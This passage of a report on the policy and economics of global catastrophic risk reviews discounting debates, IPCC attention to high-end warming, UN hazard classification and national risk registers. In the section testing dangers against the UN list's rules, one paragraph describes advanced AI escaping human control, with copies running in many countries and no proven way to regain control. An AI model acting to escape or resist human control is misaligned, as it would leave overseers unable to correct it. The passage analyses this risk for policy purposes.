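The case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on such estimates. Shulman and Thornley cite a figure of $16 trillion for the damage Covid-19 did to the United States. Pandemics of that size happen about once a century, so the chance of one is roughly 1% a year. Cutting that chance by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. A government could therefore justify buying much of the protection against extinction from engineered pathogens by counting only the damage from pandemics like Covid-19.

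### How long would the future last?

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people who do count future generations often exaggerate what is at stake. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he used a simple model in which every century of human survival is worth $v$ and every century brings the same risk of extinction, $r$. Surviving the present century is then worth $v/r$, because humanity gets this century and, on average, a limited number of later ones. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$, their chance of survival rises by $fr$, and the gain is

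$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only one century of human life. A higher risk doesn't increase the gain, because it shortens the future being protected in exact proportion.

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad added that some estimates rely on a small cut in cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at any point over an immense period. Even a 1% chance of surviving for a million years requires an average extinction risk below about 1 in 2,200 per century. One generation can't achieve that alone, because its descendants would have to keep the risk low for thousands of centuries. He also doubted the enormous future populations in some calculations, which assume that people will multiply until they fill all the available space.

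The usual reply is that the present may be unusually dangerous. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 1 in 10,000 in every century after it. Cutting this century's risk from 10% to 9% gains about 100 centuries' worth of value. If the risk instead stays at 10% forever, the same cut gains only a tenth of a century's worth. The reply is valid, but it needs evidence that the risk will fall a thousandfold and stay low, and Thorstad found the arguments for this weak.

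His objection changes Matheny's result a great deal. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, it could expect to last about 1,000 years, not 1.6 million, and the cost of the asteroid programme would rise from $2.50 to $4,000 per year of life. That is still cheap by the standards of health care, where Shulman and Thornley discuss limits of $50,000 to $100,000 for a year of healthy life. So the objection refutes the claim that extinction outweighs everything else, but some prevention would still be very good value. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation also survives, because about 80% of the benefits they count go to Americans already alive, and those benefits alone are worth more than the package costs.

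Economists have kept extending the method. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates that halving all human-caused catastrophic risk over the next hundred years would bring a substantial benefit, with no discounting in the main case. It argues that ordinary discount rates of 3% to 8% far exceed the yearly chance of catastrophe and so lead people to neglect the future. One of its inputs, a natural extinction risk of around 1 in a billion a year, is doubtful because it rests partly on Tegmark and Bostrom's argument from the Earth's age, which critics have shown doesn't cover most kinds of disaster.

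The same article reviews other recent work. Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that the world should spend a significant part of its income on preventing extinction by AI. Graham and colleagues (2025) put the cost to Australia at about $4.45 billion for pandemic risk and $3.58 billion for nuclear war. Each of these studies covers only one or a few dangers, so they don't yet resolve Martin and Pindyck's objection.

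### What US federal guidance asks for

American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration. The main instructions are in Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Under the 2003 version, agencies are to discount at both 3% and 7%, and may add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. They are also to focus on benefits to people in the United States and report effects abroad separately.

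The Biden administration's November 2023 revision of the circular lowered the standard discount rate to 2%, set still lower rates for the distant future, and gave agencies more freedom to count effects abroad. These changes would have given global catastrophes more weight. At 2%, a loss 200 years away counts about 1/52 as much as one today, and at 7% about 1/750,000 as much. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version.

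The change matters much less for dangers in the near future. The benefits Shulman and Thornley calculate for their package would be worth about $1.04 trillion at 2% and $646 billion at 7%, so the package passes a cost-benefit test under either version. A larger obstacle is that the circular applies only when an agency proposes a regulation. Most of their package is public spending, and an agency that proposes no rule about a danger doesn't have to estimate the value of preventing it.

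## Climate assessment: the IPCC and high-end warming

Climate change was Weitzman's main example of a danger with no clear upper limit. Governments and economists get much of what they know about its effects from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body whose scientists periodically assess the published research. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts, and ways to cut emissions. The IPCC has completed six assessments and is working on a seventh. It does no original research, so it has little to assess on the worst cases if few people study them. Several researchers argue that both the literature and the IPCC's reports focus too much on mild warming.

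### Counting degrees

The most direct evidence comes from two studies by Florian Jehn and colleagues, who later led the survey of research on global catastrophic risk. In the first, *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) searched the IPCC's fifth assessment and all its special reports up to 2020 for temperatures written in the form "3°C". They compared how often each temperature was mentioned with how likely that much warming is, using probabilities from a book by Weitzman and Gernot Wagner. Their main comparison assumed 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, a level that many scenarios pass by 2100.

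| Warming | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6°C or more | 10% | Under 1% |

Warming of 3°C, the most likely outcome, received less than 3% of mentions, while 1.5°C received more than half. Warming of 1.5°C was overrepresented even without the special report devoted entirely to it.

The search also counted temperatures that did not refer to global warming, so extreme warming received even less coverage than the count suggests. For example, the fifth assessment's report on impacts mentioned 8°C three times, but one mention referred to local warming in the Arctic and another to the temperature that suits salmon.

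The result depends partly on the assumed concentration. Mentions of different levels of warming matched their probabilities at around 450 parts per million, or 550 if the special report on 1.5°C is excluded. The researchers thought such low concentrations unlikely without radical change, since the air already contained more than 410 parts per million when the study appeared. The gap between mentions and probabilities also looks somewhat larger than it is, because the probabilities describe the warming that would eventually follow from each concentration, perhaps centuries later, whereas most climate projections stop at 2100.

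The second study, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), covered about 11,000 mentions of warming levels in reports from all six IPCC assessments. The first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C. In the sixth, only 14% of mentions were of warming above 2°C, while 49% were of 1.5°C. Without the special report on 1.5°C, that 49% share would still have been 45%.

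Jehn and colleagues thought the most likely cause of the change was the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. Better news about the climate did not seem to explain the change, because although newer research had made very high warming look less likely, it had made very low warming look even less likely.

When Jehn posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers replied that reports written after the Paris Agreement would naturally keep repeating its targets. The study's method counts a sentence about governments' goals the same as a projection of how 1.5°C of warming would affect harvests. One reader suggested checking how many of the low temperatures appeared beside phrases such as "Paris Agreement". The study did not check this, so it shows clearly that the reports' language changed, but not how much the underlying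 research did.

### Do scientists avoid drama?

Another line of evidence compares old predictions with what happened. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed several such comparisons in *Climate change prediction*. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice had shrunk faster than in any of the models that the fourth assessment used. Frozen soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, yet no IPCC projection had included the gases they would release as they thawed. There were exceptions, such as the first assessment, in 1990, which had overestimated the rise in temperature.

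Brysse and colleagues called the pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint, so they demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Accusations of alarmism give climate scientists a further reason to be careful.

The pattern is better supported than the explanation for it. In the post *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) found the explanation unconvincing. He thought the failed predictions mostly showed that scientists trust what they can calculate more than what they can only describe. He also cited colleagues who had made very dramatic predictions, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, by extending a curve without a physical basis. Another scientist replied under the post that such people were exceptions, because anyone who makes a bold claim risks ridicule.

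The two explanations for the underestimate call for different remedies. If scientists are timid, they need encouragement or protection. If they leave out whatever their models can't calculate, bolder scientists would produce the same underestimate, and the IPCC needs better ways to report what nobody can yet quantify.

More recent work found a bias in the opposite direction. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims, following them from the technical text of the six assessments to the IPCC's summaries and then to newspapers. At both steps, the claims moved towards the severe end of the source, although they stayed within the IPCC's accepted ranges. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticised the use of extreme scenarios, called this the first evidence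 that the IPCC process amplifies the science, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that IPCC authors always play things down. But Galiani and his co-authors compared summaries with the technical text, while Brysse and colleagues compared predictions with later climate observations, and a summary can stress the top of a range that is itself too low. Almost none of the shift came from choosing worst-case emissions scenarios, so the result is also little evidence of whether the reports cover catastrophes.

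### Targets, consensus and missing processes

Governments helped create the imbalance by asking the IPCC to study their own temperature targets. They formally adopted the 2°C target in 2010, and at the Paris summit in 2015 they asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C. There was no equivalent report on warming of 3°C or more.

Requiring consensus may also remove extreme findings. If ten authors must agree on a sentence and one thinks an ice sheet collapse is too speculative to mention, the easiest solution is to leave the collapse out. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (2022), Kemp and colleagues accepted that the IPCC's procedure tends to produce lowest-common-denominator results. Ruhl and Craig had suggested using an independent government agency instead, but Kemp and colleagues replied that other countries might not trust one country's agency.

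The hardest obstacle is technical, because climate damage often comes in chains, as when a cyclone destroys the power supply and a deadly heat wave follows. Each extra link adds another discipline and more uncertainty. In a review cited by Kemp and colleagues, only 189 of 2,143 papers on climate and health (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict.

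Even the physical part of the chain is hard to model. *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (WCRP and IPCC, 2026) reports that current Earth system models do not represent how ice sheets and ocean currents affect each other, and that they represent abrupt permafrost thaw poorly or not at all. Direct measurements of the main Atlantic current system go back only to the 2000s, too short a record to separate a lasting decline from natural variation.

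### What *Climate Endgame* proposed

*Climate Endgame*, the 2022 article that raised the threshold for global catastrophe to a loss of 25% of the world's population, was mainly a proposal for research. Kemp and colleagues thought climate change could cause worldwide collapse or even extinction, and called the subject dangerously underexplored.

Part of Kemp and colleagues' case concerns climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C, which is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's ranges. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which leaves at most 17% above 4°C if the remainder divides evenly, and the sixth assessment's "very likely" range stops at 5°C. The chance of exceeding 4.5°C is therefore probably closer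 to 10%, which is still far too large to ignore when the consequences could be so severe.

They gave four reasons to worry about a global catastrophe:

- Climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could directly set off other disasters, such as international wars or epidemics.
- Many smaller stresses, such as lost land, food shortages and economic damage, could combine and make several systems fail together, as happened in the financial crisis of 2007–2008.
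- It could leave humanity too weak to recover from a different disaster, such as a nuclear war.

The third reason is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the four leading maize-producing regions have a 7% chance of losing more than 10% of production in a given year at 2°C of warming, and an 86% chance at 4°C. They also combined climate and population projections and found that by 2070 about 2 billion people might live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, up from about 30 million today. Many of these places are in politically fragile countries.

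The first reason, which draws on earlier societies, is weaker evidence about modern society. Modern society has global trade and modern medicine, which earlier societies lacked, but it also has nuclear weapons and long supply chains that can fail. Kemp and colleagues themselves warn against drawing simple lessons from earlier societies.

The article asks whether climate change could cause a mass extinction of species and how it might kill very large numbers of people. It also asks how vulnerable societies are to chains of conflict, political instability and financial failure, and how researchers can combine the answers and account for other global dangers.

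Kemp and colleagues answer the last question by proposing an "integrated catastrophe assessment". Researchers would first map how the dangers affect one another, using published studies and expert judgement. They would then agree on a set of standard catastrophic scenarios and run them through models of food, finance and other systems. For example, they might use a model of the grain trade to test what happens if two harvests fail and exporting countries then ban sales. The results would give a rough guide to probability, and members of the public would help decide which risks to accept. Kemp and colleagues wanted the IPCC to begin with a special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of its fourteen special reports had covered.

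### The case that extremes already get too much attention

Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Justin Ritchie agreed that people should study catastrophic scenarios, but disputed the claim that researchers neglect them. The most extreme of the standard emissions scenarios, RCP8.5, implies roughly 4.3°C of warming by 2100. Their 2022 paper, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, found that RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, account for about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's two latest reports on impacts. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke added that researchers had published about 20 studies a day using these scenarios in 2022.

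The critics consider both scenarios implausible because countries have adopted climate policies and clean energy has become cheaper. They also object to SSP3-7.0, the scenario behind the estimate of 2 billion people in extreme heat, because it assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy in 2100. The high-end scenario they consider plausible leads to between 2.1°C and 3.5°C of warming by 2100. They cite projections that this would reduce global economic output by about 2% to 15%, while average incomes in most countries would still more than double, even under pessimistic assumptions about growth.

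Kemp and colleagues had estimated that the world was on course for 2.1°C to 3.9°C of warming. Pielke pointed out that this range used emissions data only up to 2015, and that a newer analysis, which Kemp and colleagues also cited, had an upper figure of 2.9°C. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* argues that as estimates of worst-case warming fell, advocates simply moved the threshold for catastrophe from five degrees to three.

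Burgess and colleagues also thought that too much attention to catastrophe could do harm:

- It can justify coercion. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.
- It can lead to rash decisions. Sri Lanka's sudden ban on synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in 2021 contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis.
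- It may worsen young people's mental health. In an international survey, 45% said that thoughts of climate change hurt their daily lives, and 40% were hesitant to have children.
- It may crowd out research on the futures that are most likely to happen.

The examples of coercion are serious, but they show what governments did with poor forecasts and bad policies, and careful research might have exposed both. The survey measured distress about climate change in general, so it can't show whether studies of collapse cause that distress. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) similarly worried that the agenda could make people feel hopeless and stop them from acting. Kemp and colleagues had already noted that studies of fearful and hopeful messages gave mixed results.

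Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting scenarios is a poor measure of research on catastrophe. A scenario describes emissions, and even moderate emissions could bring high temperatures if the climate responds strongly. A concentration that eventually causes 3°C of warming at the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity would cause 4.5°C if the sensitivity were 4.5°C. They also argued that ignorance or wild speculation would cause more distress and worse policies than careful study.

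### One in 20 or one in 10 billion?

The sharpest disagreement was over a simple calculation. The reply divided climate risk into five layers: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. Suppose each layer independently has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome. The chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

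Pielke called this a mathematical error. In his view the layers form a chain, so the probabilities should be multiplied:

$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$$

That is 1 in 10 billion, about 500 million times lower. Both calculations are correct, but the first applies if failure in any one layer is enough for a catastrophe, and the second applies if all five layers must fail.

Neither assumption is realistic. High emissions alone would not destroy a society, so the first calculation is too pessimistic. But the layers are not independent, because severe impacts can weaken a state and make a violent reaction more likely. If the first layer has a 1% chance of failing, and each failure then has a 50% chance of causing the next, the chance that all five fail is 0.01 × 0.5⁴, or about 1 in 1,600. The result depends almost entirely on how strongly the layers are linked, which *Climate Endgame* recommended that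 researchers study.

### Older research on disasters

In *Connecting disciplines and decades* (2022), Ilan Kelman, who studies disasters at University College London, welcomed the call for research but thought much of it repeated old ideas. Sociologists had studied accidents in complex systems since at least the 1980s, and disaster researchers had long debated how extreme a disaster could become. Some had found that everyday disasters harm people more over time than rare catastrophes do. Kelman also criticised the article for using the idea of tipping points without discussing evidence against it.

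In *Reply to Kelman*, Kemp and colleagues acknowledged this history but said that few of the older works considered human extinction. They said that serious attention to extinction began mainly after the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, and that systematic scholarship began in the 1990s. They also defended tipping points as a well-supported concept.

Disaster researchers know a great deal about how supply chains and emergency services fail, and it would be foolish to start studying global collapse without that knowledge. But they have mostly studied local disasters, so their findings may not hold for a collapse that affects every country.

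### Why both sides can be partly right

The two sides counted different things. The table shows how their results can all be true.

| What researchers counted | Result | What the count can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures in the sixth assessment (Jehn and colleagues) | 14% above 2°C | Whether a mention refers to a target or a projection |
| Scenarios in recent impact reports (Burgess and colleagues) | About half are RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 | Whether a study considers social breakdown |
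| Papers on climate and health (cited by Kemp and colleagues) | 9% discuss extreme effects or systemic risks | How serious those risks are |

A study that uses RCP8.5 to estimate wheat yields in 2090 would count as research on extreme scenarios, and the critics may be right that the scenario's emissions are too high. But if the study assumes that countries keep trading and farmers can still buy fertiliser, it does not examine collapse. A study of whether two failed harvests could start a war at only 2°C of warming would be much closer to the subject of *Climate Endgame*, even without an extreme scenario.

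The same distinction weakens the critics' argument from economic growth. Standard scenarios start with an assumed path for population and income, and economists usually subtract climate damage from that path. Continued growth is therefore partly assumed. The assumption may well be correct, but it can't be used as evidence that societies would survive.

Burgess and colleagues are more convincing about emissions, and using RCP8.5 as the expected future misleads people. Kemp and colleagues make the better case about the lack of research on how societies fail, which more studies of RCP8.5 would do little to fix.

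### The seventh assessment

The most extreme emissions scenario is now falling out of use. Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* describes this change and reports that President Trump presented it as an admission that earlier projections were wrong. The revision concerns how much people are likely to emit, and does not rule out the climate responding strongly to those emissions. It should settle much of the dispute over implausible emissions, but researchers who relied on RCP8.5 to study high temperatures will need another way to do so.

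The seventh assessment also gives abrupt change more space. The IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* includes the first chapter devoted to abrupt changes, tipping points, and low-likelihood, high-impact events. The chapter is to cover the evidence for such changes, the thresholds that might trigger them, possible warning signs, and their consequences for the climate. The outline mentions neither societal collapse nor human extinction, which is unsurprising because Working Group I deals with physical science. The new chapter therefore covers only the first part of the chain that *Climate Endgame* described.

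The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, and the IPCC held a workshop in Paris in November 2025, just before the assessment's authors first met. According to the organizers, participants recommended new definitions for four terms. They proposed replacing "low-likelihood high-impact outcomes" with "high impact potential events", because the old name wrongly implied that the IPCC had assessed the likelihood and found it to be low. In many cases the likelihood is unknown, and the new name would make readers less likely to assume it is low.

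The workshop addressed collapse more directly than the chapter outline does. Its recommendations distinguish shocks that a society can absorb from those that trigger a "self-sustaining socioecological collapse", and note that the same physical hazard can lead to either, depending on conditions such as governance and economic stability. They also suggest using storylines, which follow a chain of events step by step without assigning it a probability. In one of the report's examples, heat and drought in several major farming regions combine to cause a global food shortage.

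These are recommendations for how to study collapse, and the workshop did not try to assess how likely it is. They reflect the participants' views and are not IPCC policy. Human extinction was not among the four concepts the participants redefined. The WCRP is also preparing a scientific review of tipping points and their consequences, which it planned to submit in 2026. An early draft informed the workshop. The seventh assessment can draw on that review, but it will still need published studies of how climate damage could cause whole societies to collapse.

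## The United Nations list of hazards

The UN's standard list of hazards has no entry for climate change because the rules for the list exclude the underlying causes of disasters. The rules also make it hard to include several of the dangers that could cause human extinction. They don't mention probability, so these dangers could be left out without anyone judging them improbable.

### Deciding what "all hazards" means

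In 2015 UN member states adopted the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which runs until 2030. It covers both natural and human-made hazards, and calls for better ways to assess risks from "all hazards" but doesn't specify what they are. By 2018 governments were still reporting mostly on natural hazards. In 2019 UNDRR, the UN's disaster office, and the International Science Council (ISC), which represents scientific organisations worldwide, set up a working group to decide what "all hazards" should cover.

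The group started from existing glossaries and consulted more than 500 experts. The result, UNDRR's *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020), lists 302 hazards of eight types, including flash floods, lava flows, asbestos, rabies, bridge failures and wars. In October 2021 UNDRR and the International Science Council added a profile of each hazard, with a definition and examples of its causes and effects.

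The UN's definition of a hazard, which includes any process or human activity that may cause harm, would allow an almost endless list. The group therefore required every entry to pass three tests:

- It can affect a community.
- It has a measurable extent in space and time.
- People can take measures against it both in advance and in response.

The group also left out complex human activities that it could not reduce to one or a few hazards. It left out compound hazards, in which several hazards coincide, and cascading hazards, in which one sets off another. Finally, it left out the underlying drivers of disasters, giving climate change as its example.

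These rules suit the list's main purpose of giving everyone the same names for the same events. The Maldives, for example, used the list to match local words for hazards with scientific terms. If a country's records had separate entries for heatwaves and climate change, the same death might be counted twice. UNDRR also stressed that the list was not definitive, that each country should set its own priorities, and that cascading and complex hazards needed more work.

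The exclusions still matter because other organisations have adopted the list. The World Health Organization and the International Organization for Migration use the profiles in their reference systems, and UNDRR uses the names in its databases of disaster losses. A danger missing from the list has no standard name or code in those databases, and officials who start from the list have to think of it themselves.

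### Three dangers tested against the rules

An asteroid impact passes all three tests. It can destroy a town, astronomers can calculate where and when it will happen, and people can deflect the asteroid or evacuate the area. The list includes near-Earth objects and meteorite impacts, but it sorts hazards by type, not size, so it has no separate entry for an asteroid 10 km wide. On a strict reading, the third test would even exclude that asteroid, along with any other danger severe enough to cause extinction, because the test requires that people can respond and there might be nobody left. UNDRR almost certainly did not intend this.

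The list includes nuclear war under two entries, "nuclear agents" and "international armed conflict". In the wars that Xia and colleagues modelled, however, most of the deaths came later, from hunger. The list leaves out the chain from burning cities to famine because its rules exclude cascades.

Advanced AI could also cause a catastrophe if people lost control of it. This would affect communities, but the extent of the catastrophe would be hard to measure, because copies of a system could run in many countries at once. If people handed over decisions gradually, there might also be no clear moment when they lost control. Developers can test and restrict a system in advance, but nobody has a proven way to regain control afterwards. Even if the danger passed all three tests, it might count as a complex human process, because AI could contribute to cyberattacks, new pathogens and wars. A smaller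 danger, such as an AI system that shuts down a city's power grid by mistake, would pass the tests easily.

The rules would still keep nuclear famine and loss of control over AI off the list if their estimated probability rose a thousandfold. Changing the rules could therefore add these dangers where better forecasts can't.

### Calls for the UN to do more

Other UN documents also rarely mentioned most existential risks. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library and found that 67 of 97 mentions of existential risks (69%) were about nuclear war. The other 30 were about all other dangers and existential risk as a category. Boyd and Wilson urged member states to seek UN action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, similar to the UN's existing work on nuclear war and near-Earth objects.

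This count, like the searches for papers on human extinction, is better evidence of how UN bodies described these dangers than of how much work they did on them. The description still matters, because a plan for a pandemic like Covid-19 may be inadequate for one that kills a tenth of humanity.

In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres warned in *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation, that new technology, climate change and diseases from animals had made extreme risks more likely. He called for an effort to "better define and identify" catastrophic and existential risks. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (Moorhouse and Balwit, 2021) summarises his proposals, which included an Emergency Platform for responding to global crises and a Global Risk Report. Toby Ord had advised on *Our Common Agenda* and had argued that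 international institutions should prepare for disasters worse than Covid-19, including existential ones. The General Assembly was free to reject Guterres's proposals.

### Which of the 302 hazards could escalate?

Two years later, UNDRR published *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), which tried to find the most dangerous hazards on its list. The team surveyed specialists in all eight types of hazard and used 254 of the responses. It included staff from UNDRR, the ISC, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation that paid for the survey.

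Respondents judged whether a hazard could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. The researchers scored each hazard by the share of its answers that were "yes":

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes} + \text{no}}$$

International armed conflict received 26 yes answers and no noes, so it scored 100%. Flash floods received 38 yes answers and 39 noes, so they scored 49%. The researchers dropped any hazard with fewer than five answers and selected the ten with the highest agreement:

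- **Geological:** volcanic gases and aerosols.
- **Biological:** deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms.
- **Technological:** nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, and hazards related to the Internet of things (physical objects connected to the internet).
- **Social:** international armed conflict and environmental degradation from conflict.

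Respondents also named climate change and AI as missing from the UN's list. Stauffer and colleagues thought the list probably omitted them because each groups several hazards together or is still emerging. They described climate change as an amplifier of many other hazards, and AI as both an existential risk in itself and a "transformative process" that could increase the danger of wars, cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. They suggested that UNDRR and the ISC consider the finding when they next revise the list.

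The ten hazards are a doubtful guide to existential risk, partly because of how they were scored. More respondents thought flash floods could escalate (38) than thought armed conflict could (26), but many others disagreed about floods. A rarely discussed hazard can get a perfect score if the only people who answer are a few specialists who all consider it serious.

Having few responses makes this worse. If experts are evenly divided about a hazard and only five answer, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five will say yes. If all 302 hazards were like this, about nine would score 100% by luck. Luck can't explain the result for armed conflict, because the chance of 26 yes answers in a row would be about 1 in 67 million. But Stauffer and colleagues give counts only for armed conflict and flash floods, so readers can't tell how reliable the other nine choices are.

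Specialists may also overrate the dangers they study, which would help explain why algal blooms are among the ten. These blooms kill fish and can poison people who eat seafood, but it is hard to see how they could kill a tenth of humanity, the threshold that Stauffer and colleagues adopted for a global catastrophe. Antimicrobial resistance makes ordinary infections much harder to treat. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that it was associated with 4.95 million deaths in 2019, which is terrible but only about 1/160 of the threshold. Asteroids are not among the ten, even though the same study gives them as an example of something that could directly cause extinction.

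Some names also changed between the list and the results. The UN list has entries for pandemic influenza, Covid-19 and many other diseases, but none called "deadly pandemics", so the ten seem to combine or rename some original entries. Stauffer and colleagues did not claim that the ten were complete or in order of importance, and used them mainly to look for shared traits. The finding that AI and climate change were missing doesn't depend on the scoring, since anyone can check it.

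The traits turn out to be more useful than the ten hazards. Several of them conflict with the rules for getting onto the list.

| Trait of hazards that could escalate | Rule for the UN list |
|---|---|
| They cause rapid chains of damage across many systems | Exclude cascading hazards |
| They overwhelm the usual means of response and recovery | Include only hazards that people can take measures against |
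| It is hard to predict where and how fast systems will fail | Include only hazards with a measurable extent in space and time |
| Many emerge from human decisions about new technology | Exclude complex human processes |

The match is not exact. A flood can overwhelm a city's emergency services even though useful measures exist, and Stauffer and colleagues gave examples of each trait but did not score every hazard for it. Still, the pattern suggests that rules designed to keep the list clear and measurable tend to remove the dangers most likely to become global catastrophes.

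Stauffer and colleagues concluded that central parts of government should probably take responsibility for these dangers, because disaster agencies would struggle with the extra burden. They also wanted planners to look for "circuit-breakers", actions that could stop a disaster from growing. Planners can do this without knowing the probability of extinction. A reserve communication system, for example, could be worth having whether a cyberattack or a solar storm had disabled the main one.

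### What changed in 2025

The revision that followed involved 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations and produced a list of 281 hazards, according to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025). The new list is shorter than the old one mainly because the reviewers merged overlapping entries. For example, they combined four entries for tsunamis with different causes into one. They also added hazards such as space debris, tunnel failure and ammonium nitrate, which has caused many large explosions.

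The most relevant change was a new section in each profile on links between hazards. UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a preliminary report on the revision, describes three kinds of link:

- One hazard can trigger another. A tropical storm may flood the sewers, which may lead to an outbreak of cholera.
- One hazard can amplify another by making it more likely or more severe, as drought does with wildfires.
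- Two hazards can compound each other by striking the same place or at the same time, as when an earthquake happens during extreme cold.

The new diagrams show only the first kind. A profile's text may mention amplification where information is available, but UNDRR and ISC acknowledged that their approach was "highly simplified" and did not capture compound hazards. They thought including every possible interaction was unrealistic and wanted to keep the profiles practical.

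The diagrams partly correct the earlier exclusion of cascading hazards, because a planner can now follow a chain from one profile to the next. They help less with climate change and AI, the two drivers that respondents had named in 2023, because these matter largely as amplifiers of other hazards, and the diagrams leave out amplification. The list also omits the final step in some of the worst chains. A reader could piece together much of a nuclear winter from the entries for nuclear agents, fire, smoke and cold waves, but there is no entry for famine.

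PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) lists all 281 hazards by name. None of the names includes artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear winter, extinction or global catastrophe. The list has entries for sea level rise, biological agents, cyberbullying and snakebites. The reviewers reorganised the cyber hazards and added entries for denial-of-service attacks and phishing, but none for AI. They also removed the separate entry for the Internet of things, one of the ten hazards that Stauffer and colleagues had selected two years earlier.

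UNDRR and ISC may still add an entry for AI. They recommended that future reviews look more closely for emerging hazards, and the new numbering system makes them easier to add. However, the 2025 report restates the original tests and exclusions, which favour a narrow entry on AI accidents or misuse. Such an entry would help regulators, but it would not represent the risk of extinction any better than the existing entry for near-Earth objects does.

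### The Global Risk Report

The UN has done more on existential risk outside the hazard list. UNDRR published a study of existential risk and rapid technological change in 2023, and in 2025 it published a review by Sundaram and Mani jointly with the ISC. The General Assembly also created a panel on the effects of nuclear war, and the UN produced the risk report that Guterres had called for.

For the *UN Global Risk Report* (2024), researchers surveyed more than 1,100 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 136 countries. They asked about 28 risks, chosen from more than 100 candidates, and were not bound by the hazard list's restrictions. The 28 include AI and other frontier technologies, biological risks, weapons of mass destruction, and failure to act on climate change, each as a separate risk.

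The report combined respondents' views of likelihood and severity into a single importance score for each risk. Climate inaction came first with 37.2 and disinformation third with 35.4. Biological risks came eleventh, a new pandemic twelfth, weapons of mass destruction sixteenth and AI seventeenth, with scores between 31.0 and 32.3. The report also named 11 "global vulnerabilities", which respondents considered important and poorly prepared for. These include AI, biological risks and a new pandemic. Large-scale war is not among them, although it scored slightly higher than biological risks for importance and the same for preparedness.

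The survey is good evidence of what worries people who work on global problems, but its scores provide little information about existential risk. The highest score was only about 1.6 times the lowest, whereas the expected losses from two dangers can differ by a factor of thousands. The question on timing was about when each risk would seriously harm "a substantial portion of humanity", which could describe a recession as well as a nuclear war. The 28 risks do not include extinction or the worldwide collapse of society. Stauffer and colleagues and Sundaram and Mani supplied definitions of existential risk, as Guterres had asked, but UNDRR and the ISC have not yet added it to their list.

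## National risk registers and the US assessment of global catastrophe

National governments do much of the practical work of preparing for disasters, and they keep their own lists of risks. *National Risk Assessments*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), dates this practice to the early 2000s, when European governments began to assess civil dangers together instead of leaving each to the police, disaster agencies or industrial regulators. Britain publishes a shortened version of its classified assessment as the National Risk Register. The United States has gone further, at least in law, by requiring an assessment of existential risk.

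### How a national risk assessment is made

The British process, as the UK Government describes it in its guide to the 2026 register, is fairly typical:

1. Officials ask experts which dangers to include and give each one to a government department.
2. The department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the danger once it has excluded "highly unlikely extremes".
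3. It estimates the chance of that scenario over the next five years, or two years if the danger is a deliberate attack.
4. It scores the damage from 1 to 5.
5. Panels of experts review the scores, and officials plot the results on a matrix.

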